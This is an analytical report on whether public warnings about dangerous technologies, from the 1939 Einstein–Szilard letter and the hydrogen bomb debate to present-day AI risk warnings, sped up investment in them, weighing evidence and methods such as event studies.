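# Did public warnings about powerful technologies accelerate investment in them?

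## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Scientists, officials and company founders have warned governments and the public about dangerous new technologies since at least 1939, when physicists alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. They have also warned about genetic engineering, biological weapons, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Most want others to take precautions, slow down or stop. Some historians, AI researchers and critics argue that the warnings have often had the opposite effect, because anyone who calls a technology dangerous also tells listeners that it is powerful, which attracts money, talent and governments.

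The argument has become familiar because of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

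### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak form of the claim is that some people read or heard a warning and, because of it, invested money or effort that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or come later. The strong form is that warnings sped up the development of the technology as a whole.

People easily move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres first suggests that without a conference Yudkowsky co-founded, the AI company DeepMind might not have started, "or at least not when it did". Torres later concludes that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to build AGI at all. The first claim concerns one company and perhaps a few years, so evidence for it does not establish the second, which concerns every company and government in the field.

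Suppose a warning persuades a wealthy donor to found a laboratory with $100 million and fifty engineers. The weak claim is then true. But the field has gained little if those engineers would otherwise have done similar work at Google and other backers would have funded a similar laboratory a year later. A single candid memo can prove the weak claim, but testing the strong one requires an estimate of what everybody else would have done without the warning. People who warn have reason to choose their audience carefully if only the weak claim is true, and may have reason to keep quiet if the strong one is.

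In this report, a warning is a statement that a technology could do grave harm, made to change what others do. It can be a private letter to a president or an open letter with thousands of signatures. It need not be true. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, was an alleged Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Investment means money, skilled people or government effort put into developing a technology, and a warning can affect one of these without the others. Acceleration means more investment, or earlier investment, than there would have been without the warning. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so growth in investment after a warning does not by itself show acceleration.

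### How a warning could raise investment

In the simplest channel, a warning leads someone to build the technology for fear that an enemy or competitor will build it first. In September 2026, amid calls to slow AI down, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a reason why the danger itself may not restrain anyone. If a catastrophe would strike every player, the risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys, so the size of the disaster has no deterrent effect. This explains why a warning might fail to slow a race, but to speed one up, the warning has to change what the rivals believe about each other or about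 the prize.

A warning can also make people notice a technology they had overlooked, and this effect does not require a rival. The standard account is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an "attention hazard" as the risk that arises from merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when they are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to search through, and public discussion of the worst ones shortens the search. Defenders who talk mostly about viral attacks signal that viruses are a promising place to look, and the better they rank their own weak points, the more useful the ranking is to an attacker. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

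Bostrom was writing about adversaries, so applying the idea to investors extends it. The logic carries over fairly well, because an investor seeking profit or prestige also has many places to look. Bostrom acknowledged that studying existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, might do more harm than good, but hoped that on balance it would not. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not measure how common or serious any of them is.

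With the signal of power, people who already know about a technology hear "this is dangerous" as "this works and matters". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, built a formal model of this channel. Laboratory A finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it; laboratory B sees the warning and decides whether to speed up. Speeding up is worth v_H to B if A has made a breakthrough and a smaller amount, v_L, if A has not. It costs c, plus an extra h once the danger is confirmed, because B would suffer in an accident too. After a warning, B gains from speeding up only if it puts the chance that A is ahead at or above

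u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

With invented values of 10 and 2 for the two gains, 4 for the cost and 2 for the added danger, the threshold is (4 + 2 − 2) / (10 − 2), or one half. The warning makes hurrying less attractive to B by confirming the danger. But it also raises B's estimate of the probability that A is ahead, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects. In this model, a warning would never make B hurry if danger and progress were unrelated.

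The mechanism is coherent in the model, but it is harder to say whether it operates in practice. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased AI system had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving vetted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Acceleration also does not necessarily increase the overall danger. In the same model, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk on balance, even though the rival speeds up.

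An essay in Undark suggested that the AI community may talk of extinction partly to reinforce the idea that its technology has enormous potential. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for a related habit among critics, which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around its target. The post *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* describes a community that was already discussing the danger before DeepMind was founded in 2010. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies made the worry up, but those early warnings could still have attracted investment, since a sincere warning can do that as well as a cynical one. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, shares the Undark essay's suspicion but notes that the nuclear energy industry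 always played down its risks, which counts against the idea that talk of danger generally helps sell a technology.

Entry by the worried happens when some people who believe a warning build the technology themselves, hoping to do it more safely. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was convinced of the dangers of AI by Yudkowsky's blog posts, led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to Torres in Salon. The fifth channel, legitimacy through rules, works more slowly. Safety rules adopted after a warning can reassure universities and shareholders who had avoided an unregulated field. This is one reading of what happened to biotechnology after the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

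### How a warning could lower it

Warnings can also have their intended effect. Governments may restrict or ban the work, funders may withdraw, or researchers may agree to a moratorium, a usually temporary halt. Stigma can keep people out of a field before any rule exists. Bostrom describes able researchers and their sponsors avoiding subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves.

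Scientists may also leave. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", as Fortune (2026) recounts. Such a departure takes skill away from a company, but it can also suggest to investors that the technology is powerful. Hinton told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and was now revising that estimate down, which an investor could easily take as a reason to invest. Acceleration depends on the net effect, and a list of only the people who left or only the people who joined shows just part of it.

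### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The most serious difficulty in testing the claim is that a discovery can prompt both the warning and the investment, so the two can appear together even though neither caused the other. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement came with summaries of the model's test scores, and a competitor who reacted could have been reacting to the scores rather than the warning. Ding cites a case in which news of progress was enough without any warning. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone outside had made a breakthrough.

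A trend can produce the same illusion even without a discovery. Suppose investment in a technology doubles every year, from $100 million in year one to $400 million in year three, and a famous scientist publishes a warning at the end of year three. If the trend continued, investment would reach $1,600 million in year five. The table gives three possible outcomes for that year.

| What the warning really did | Investment in year five | Rise since year three | True effect in year five |
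|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,600 million | $1,200 million | $0 |
| Sped investment up | $2,000 million | $1,600 million | +$400 million |
| Slowed investment down | $1,200 million | $800 million | −$400 million |

Comparing investment before and after the warning suggests that the warning caused a large increase in every case, including the one in which it held investment back. In the second row, this method overstates the effect fourfold. The true gain there, 25% more investment, is also small when measured in time, because at this rate of growth the field would have reached the same level on its own about four months later. These calculations assume that investment would have kept doubling. If it had been about to level off in year four, the warning in the first row would deserve much more credit. Only outside evidence, such as investment in a similar technology that drew no warning,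 could help show which assumption is right.

Choosing famous cases also distorts the sample. Suppose fifty technologies attract warnings and ten of them later grow enormously, for reasons unrelated to the warnings. A historian who chooses cases from those ten will find a warning before every boom and miss the other forty, which might have shown warnings followed by no boom. In Ding's model, laboratories with the most valuable leads withhold their findings more often, because they lose most when a rival speeds up. Public warnings are then also not a random sample of the dangers that laboratories have found.

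Founders may also misremember their motives. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58 percent disagreed with the earlier ones. Golden suggested faulty memory or a wish to show past behaviour in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the situation "not so dire", provided that researchers use reliable measures. A founder's casual remark is hardly a reliable measure. In his post about Yudkowsky, Altman was recalling the founding of OpenAI more than seven years earlier and the funding of DeepMind, a company he did not run, about twelve years earlier. Even Torres thinks he was partly trolling. Founders also have a reason to say they were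 worried about the danger, since it sounds nobler than saying they saw a market.

### How an event study works

For anything with a daily market price, economists have a more disciplined method, the event study, which compares the price just after an announcement with the price expected without it. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) defines the abnormal return as the observed return minus the predicted one.

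A share might usually move 1.5 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. If the market falls 2 percent on the day of a warning, the predicted fall for the share is 3 percent. If the share falls only 1 percent, its abnormal return (the actual return minus the predicted one) is plus 2 percent, even though a newspaper might report that the warning hurt it. If the abnormal returns over the next two days are plus 0.5 and minus 1 percent, the three-day total is plus 1.5 percent.

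Whether 1.5 percent means anything depends on how much the share's returns vary on ordinary days. If its daily abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percent (one standard deviation), the noise over three days is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 percent, and a total of 1.5 percent is unremarkable. Noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so over a year of 250 trading days it reaches nearly 32 percent, and an effect would have to be roughly 60 percent to stand out. This is one reason Kothari and Warner trust short windows and find serious limits in windows of a year or more, where small errors in the predicted return also add up.

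The subtraction alone does not prove cause. A textbook chapter, *Event Studies*, also requires that the market did not anticipate the event, that no other news fell in the same window and that the prediction was sound. Warnings often fail the first condition because the same people tend to repeat them for years. A price reaction also differs from investment as defined above, because the price of a coin or a share can jump without anyone hiring an engineer. The method cannot be applied to private start-ups or secret weapons programmes because they have no share price.

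### Which evidence counts for most

The best evidence is a record made when the decision was taken, such as a minute, a letter or a budget request that gives the warning as a reason. Historians have long preferred such documents, a rule that *In Defence of History* traces to the nineteenth-century German historian Leopold von Ranke, who told scholars to rely on papers from the time under study and to avoid memoirs written afterwards. These records can still mislead, because a general who wants a bigger budget has a reason to cite a threat. They also show only why one person or committee acted, which can settle the weak claim but not the strong one.

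Price or spending data come next, provided that they are compared with a predicted return, an earlier trend, or a similar field without a warning. They can show the size of the effect and cover a whole industry, which the strong claim requires. But they seldom show anyone's reasons, and their reliability depends on the comparison.

Recollection ranks third. It is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest or when several people who have not conferred remember the same thing.

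The weakest evidence is that investment rose after warnings were made. Axios observed that AI companies have spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous while the business of building it has grown enormously, but both could have happened whether the warnings helped the business, hurt it or made no difference. Timing is just as inconclusive for individuals. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and four months later he announced an AI company of his own. The danger may have drawn him in, but the dates are equally consistent with his having started the company anyway and wanting his competitors to wait.

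## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that physicists might soon be able to build extremely powerful bombs from uranium, and that Germany might already be interested. Six years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The letter is the most famous example of a warning that seems to have produced the thing it warned about, by raising fear of a rival. The warning was private, and the government circulated copies only after it had used the bomb. Unlike most people who warn about a technology, Einstein and the physicists who drafted the letter with him wanted more research, and sooner, so any acceleration it caused was intended.

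### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The letter's main author was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. Before writing it, he had tried to keep the science secret. In January 1939 he learned that two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron (a particle with no electric charge) can split in two and release energy. If the split also released new neutrons, these could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which would produce power if controlled and might cause an explosion if not.

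Szilard wanted to find out whether the neutrons existed and, if they did, to hide the fact from Germany. In reminiscences recorded about twenty years later and published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi, the Italian Nobel laureate then at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Both men thought they were being conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

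On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter only in private. On 3 March Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor. They and Fermi's group sent their results to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication.

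Joliot's group announced the same discovery in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi now saw no point in silence. Szilard argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because otherwise they would know his results without his knowing theirs. A few weeks later George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish everything. According to Szilard, this was partly because a colleague wrongly believed that the results had already leaked to Illinois.

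The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the American government's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in 1945. Smyth writes that leading American and British physicists had agreed to a voluntary ban on publication. Joliot refused, apparently because an American letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year.

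### The letter and the $6,000

Officials had heard about fission before Einstein wrote to the president. In March 1939 Fermi explained it to the Navy, which asked him to keep it informed and did nothing else. In July Szilard calculated that a chain reaction might work if graphite slowed the neutrons, since slow neutrons split uranium more readily. He now worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and went to see Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, persuaded Szilard that the letter should go to Roosevelt instead.

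The letter of 2 August 1939 is barely two typed pages long. According to *The "Einstein Letter"* (Stoff, 2011), Einstein wrote that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. He asked for permanent contact between the administration and the physicists, help with funds, and attention to the supply of uranium ore, but not for a crash programme to build a bomb.

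Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Sachs did not see the president until 11 October. In *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, Gosling (1999) writes that Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about money, but that a second meeting over breakfast convinced him. Roosevelt replied to Einstein on 19 October. Szilard and his friends had taken the long wait as indifference, though most of it passed before Sachs delivered the letter.

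Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the physicists planned to ask only for the government's blessing, so that they could raise private funds. But the Army's representative asked how much money they needed, and Szilard said that graphite would cost about $2,000 and further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. By Szilard's account, the officer then explained that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale decided wars anyway. When Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied that in that case perhaps Congress could cut the Army's budget, the officer told them they could have the $2,000.

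The first grant was $6,000. Smyth cites a memorandum of 20 February 1940 reporting that the Army and Navy had transferred that amount, and Gosling gives the same sum. It was small even by the standards of the research. The American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* gives $33,000 as Szilard's estimate for the graphite alone.

Szilard called the months after the meeting the most curious period of his life. He recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Fermi had turned to studying cosmic rays. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper explaining how a chain reaction in uranium and graphite could work, sent it to the *Physical Review*, and asked the journal to delay publication. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up,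 and Sachs told the White House.

Szilard's biographer William Lanouette calls this blackmail. Tillman (2014), in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, reports his view and adds that the threat made the government pay. The dates contradict this, because Briggs had reported the transfer more than two weeks before Einstein's letter. The threat did help bring about another committee meeting in late April, but the members made no definite recommendations and waited for Fermi to measure how many neutrons graphite absorbed.

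In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a new technical group as soon as it met. Szilard recalled the explanation that if the government spent heavily and failed, Congress might ask why it had taken advice from people who were not long-standing citizens. With France about to fall, Roosevelt had approved a National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator. The new committee took over the uranium work. The figures below come from Smyth and AIP, except the last, which is the amount requested by the Military Policy Committee, the small group that later supervised the project.

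| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Materials for the graphite experiments |
| July 1940 | $100,000 | Research on separating uranium isotopes, run by the Navy's laboratory |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | Chain-reaction research at Columbia |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000 | All sixteen projects approved up to then |
| December 1942 | At least $315 million | Request for the full bomb project |

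In November 1941, more than two years after Einstein signed the letter, uranium was still a minor part of American war research. By then Bush's committee had approved several million dollars for a single radar laboratory.

### The British calculation

American physicists were thinking mainly about a reactor. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A chain reaction with slow neutrons would also make a poor bomb, because the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. This is why Einstein had imagined a bomb so heavy that a boat would have to carry it.

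Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, using fast neutrons. Their result was only about 5 kilograms. In a secret memorandum they warned that Germany might build such a bomb and that the only effective defence would be the ability to retaliate with the same weapon. Like the Einstein–Szilard letter, the memorandum was a private warning based on fear of a rival, but it contained a calculation that other physicists could check.

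The memorandum reached the government's scientific advisers in March 1940, and by April a British committee, later codenamed MAUD, was studying the bomb. By December one of its researchers had estimated that a plant separating a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million. In its report of July 1941, the committee concluded that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The committee also argued that no nation would want to risk being without such a weapon (*MAUD Committee Report*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

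Bush had been looking for a reason either to fund the work or to stop it. In May 1941 the National Academy of Sciences told him that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, and in a second review on 11 July it could promise no immediate applications. Days later Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the British report. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, came to America that summer and argued in person for pursuing the bomb.

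Conant had argued for shelving uranium research until the end of the war. When colleagues showed him plans for a definite weapon that September, he responded that "we must do it first", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). Fear of a rival clearly mattered to him, but it did not make him want the project until he believed that the bomb would work.

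On 9 October 1941 Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible. Bush could find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but he needed further permission to start production. On 11 October, according to Time's *Atomic Age*, Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill to propose working together. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the uranium group, as Smyth records. Roosevelt endorsed the bomb findings in January 1942, and in March he told Bush that time was "very much of the essence".

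The British forecast that persuaded Bush was too optimistic. It put the bomb two years away in July 1941, which meant the summer of 1943, but the first test took place in July 1945. The disappointing American review had been closer on the date.

### What public information did

Scientists had talked openly about atomic explosions for decades before any government paid to pursue them. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the discussion back to 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel shortly before the First World War. By 1939 it was "common knowledge" that fission had brought such a bomb closer, yet most nuclear physicists expected building one to be a task for the next generation. Publicity had made people notice the idea without making it urgent. Szilard seems to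 have been one of the few people it affected deeply. He recalled that when he heard of fission, he felt Wells's predictions had suddenly become real.

Joliot's announcement in *Nature* may have had a larger effect. About five weeks after it appeared, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about the military uses of fission. The French result plausibly prompted them, because it showed that a chain reaction might be possible. But Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and laboratories in several countries were looking for the neutrons it releases, so German physicists would probably have reached the same conclusion within months. Joliot also did not intend his scientific paper as a warning.

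There is better evidence that French publications helped the Americans. Early in 1940 Szilard read a second paper by Joliot's group, on a chain reaction in uranium and water. He concluded from its data that the mixture had come very close to sustaining a chain reaction and that replacing the water with graphite should be enough. This led him to write the paper that he then threatened to publish. By late April 1940 Briggs's committee had also heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium, which Smyth lists as one of two new facts before the meeting.

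American scientists finally began to withhold papers that spring, through a voluntary system in which journal editors sent possibly sensitive manuscripts to a committee of physicists. In June, two researchers at Berkeley still published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and the British embassy protested. But so many physicists soon joined war work that the committee had few papers to review.

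Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, inferred that there was a secret American project, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Ruzza says in passing in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* that the withheld publications aroused Soviet interest and that Flyorov's letter accelerated the Soviet programme. This is an example of the danger Bostrom described, in which an attempt to hide an idea reveals its value. It is less clear how much difference this made, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work and the Soviet effort stayed small until late in the war.

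### Did the letter start the programme?

Many popular accounts say that the Einstein–Szilard letter accelerated investment in the atomic bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) states that the letter "led to the establishment of the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the bomb. Stoff also credits the letter with starting the steps that led to the project.

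In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues against entering races with rivals who may not be racing. He estimates that scientists' advocacy for the bomb and their work on it brought nuclear weapons forward by "perhaps a decade". The project cost 0.4 percent of American national income in its most expensive year, which he thinks would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He adds that no other major power made a comparable effort during the war. His estimate does not depend on the letter alone, and in reply to a reader he agreed that the United States had done very little between 1939 and the British intervention of 1941.

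The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the letter mattered much. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he argues that something like the Uranium Committee might have formed without it, and that the committee was not clearly necessary for the bomb. By early 1941 its members had decided that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. He thinks that if the work had stayed at that stage, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The push to go further came from Britain, and Bush and his allies then took over the work from the committee.

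The official histories fit Wellerstein's account better. Smyth devotes half a sentence to Einstein's letter in his chapter on these years, and his closing summary does not mention Einstein. He attributes the decision of December 1941 to the final Academy report and the information from Britain. Gosling calls Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 the first decision among many and credits the MAUD report with helping the American effort "turn the corner".

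The government helped make the letter famous. Wellerstein explains that officials slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's report. Einstein was a celebrated pacifist, so his support made the bomb easier to defend.

Even so, the letter helped the research. The first grant bought the graphite for Fermi's measurements, and their good results in May 1940 strengthened the case for the $40,000 contract at Columbia. That research led to the first working reactor, in December 1942, and so to a way of making plutonium. Private support was not easy to find. Five days before the committee first met, Szilard asked Union Carbide to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, and the company refused.

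Other work did not depend on Einstein. The Naval Research Laboratory had consulted an expert about separating isotopes in March 1939, five months before Einstein signed the letter. Private foundations paid for most of the university research in 1939 and 1940. Without the letter, the graphite experiments might have started some months later. The bomb itself might have arrived at about the same time, because the large effort did not begin until the British findings arrived.

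Ruzza looked for a point at which the letter's failure would have mattered and found none. If Sachs had failed, Ruzza argues, Szilard would have found another way to reach Roosevelt. Szilard had considered the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a messenger, until Lindbergh gave a speech favouring isolationism. By this argument the letter was replaceable, but only by another warning from the same people. The argument does not cover the case in which no physicist warned any government.

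Warnings of that broader kind probably did matter. Frisch and Peierls wrote partly from fear of Germany, and AIP concludes that scientists got money and institutional support for wartime fission research only because of that fear. In 1941 the physicist Karl Compton also told Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress. But it is hard to imagine nobody raising the alarm, because fission was discovered in Germany nine months before war began in Europe, and many of the physicists who understood it were refugees from Hitler. Once physicists had shown that a bomb might be possible, the war gave governments a reason to pay for one.

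Belfield's figure of a decade looks high for the delay if the United States had waited until peacetime. The real project took about three years and seven months from Conant's announcement to the first test. At the same speed, a programme begun in September 1945 would have produced a bomb in the spring of 1949, nearly four years late. At half the speed, it would have taken until late 1952, a little over seven years late. A decade's delay would require a later start or a still slower pace. That is possible, since few peacetime governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon, but the MAUD committee's remark that no nation would want to be without one suggests that somebody would have tried soon after the war.

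### Germany's decision and the scientists' regrets

The feared German programme never became an attempt to build a bomb on the American scale. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Werner Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, in June 1942 that nuclear energy had great promise but offered little chance of a bomb in the near term, and Germany decided not to proceed. Belfield lists the reasons: a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Heisenberg also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. That danger may have discouraged investment, though the practical objections were sufficient without it.

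German leaders had heard from their own physicists about the possibility of an atomic bomb since 1939, but they chose not to try to build one. The basic physics was the same everywhere, but only the United States, which had money to spare and advisers who believed a bomb could be ready before the war ended, started a huge programme. Six months after the German decision, the Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt for hundreds of millions of dollars.

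The American effort continued even without a German rival. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb programme to deter. Belfield says Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

Szilard stayed, but by the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he doubted that the United States needed the weapon. In March Einstein signed another letter to get Szilard a meeting with Roosevelt, who died before they could meet. In July Szilard organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, asking President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. It warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons, American cities would face "sudden annihilation". According to Belfield, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

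Einstein later regretted signing the first letter. Discover's *Chain Reaction* reports him saying that he would not have taken part if he had known the Germans would fail. But he also found "some justification" in the danger that they would succeed, according to The JC's *On this day*. These remarks are good evidence of why he signed but weak evidence of what the letter accomplished, because Bush deliberately kept him out of the bomb project. Einstein described his role modestly, as Szilard's "mailbox".

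## Nuclear warnings after 1945: the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The physicists who warned Roosevelt in 1939 wanted him to pay for research on an atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb warned the public because they wanted nations to give up such weapons. In 1949 government advisers secretly warned against building the hydrogen bomb, which would be much more powerful. In 1957 a secret panel warned that Soviet missiles would soon threaten the United States. This panel was worried about a rival who might have a weapon, rather than about the weapon itself as in the two earlier postwar warnings, and it asked for more American weapons. If a build-up followed, it was what the panel had wanted.

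### The scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1947

The scientists campaigned for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. They decided that fear was the best way to win support. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you". A Chicago radio programme described an imaginary atomic attack after which troops simply closed the city, and another in *Reader's Digest* left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, also quotes the office manager of a scientists' group, who advised one of its speakers to "scare them a little".

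Some people objected at the time. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the scientists to talk about the promise of cooperation instead. In 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, called fear "an unreliable ally".

Boyer, a historian of American culture, argues that the campaign's main effect was probably to build support for stockpiling atomic bombs. The scientists were trying to teach the public that the bomb was terrifyingly powerful and that only diplomacy could remove the danger. The public learned the first lesson but, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, concluded that the safest country would be the one with the most and biggest bombs. If Boyer is right, the warning convinced people of the bomb's power, and fear of the Soviet Union determined how they responded.

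Boyer's best evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, a leader of the campaign. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated" and had frightened many of them into "abject fear or blind hatred". He was admitting his own failure, which makes his judgement more credible, though he was also writing during the Korean War, when people were calling for the use of atomic weapons. Boyer also points to the public's overwhelming support for the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Urey's career fits the argument too. By January 1950 he was giving a speech in favour of the hydrogen bomb, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission.

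None of this shows that the campaign made the arsenal larger. Boyer says that a wave of fear swept the country as soon as the news of Hiroshima arrived, before the scientists had organised. He also acknowledges that Soviet policy and anti-Communism at home had an effect. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that in 1948 Communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Either event could have made Americans want more bombs even without the campaign. Boyer does not compare people who had heard the scientists with people who had not. The public support he cites for the hydrogen bomb came after Truman's decision, so it cannot have caused that decision.

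Boyer wrote the essay in the 1980s to caution a new generation of activists, after an antinuclear lecture reminded him of the sermons about hell he had heard as a boy. His case that the campaign failed is strong, since international control collapsed and the arms race began. The evidence that it backfired is weaker, though the campaign may have made a build-up easier to win support for.

### The secret advice against the hydrogen bomb

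A hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, join together. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, with no theoretical limit. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had studied the idea since the war without knowing whether it would work.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Most experts had expected the Russians to need four or five years after the war, but Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, two leaders of the American wartime project, had guessed about twenty, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

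The push for the Super began within a week. By 30 September Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, had drafted a memorandum supporting it. On 5 October he raised it with Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed never to have heard of the Super but was immediately interested and wanted the question brought to him quickly. By 10 October two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, had visited Edward Teller, the weapon's chief advocate, at Los Alamos and met Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, for lunch. Hewlett and Duncan report that John Manley, a physicist who opposed the Super, complained that the military had seen no need for it before 23 September.

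Lilienthal then asked for the opinion of the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949) secretly recommended against an all-out effort. Six members wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They thought building it would not deter the Russians from doing the same, and that the existing American stockpile would be enough to retaliate if the Russians used one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

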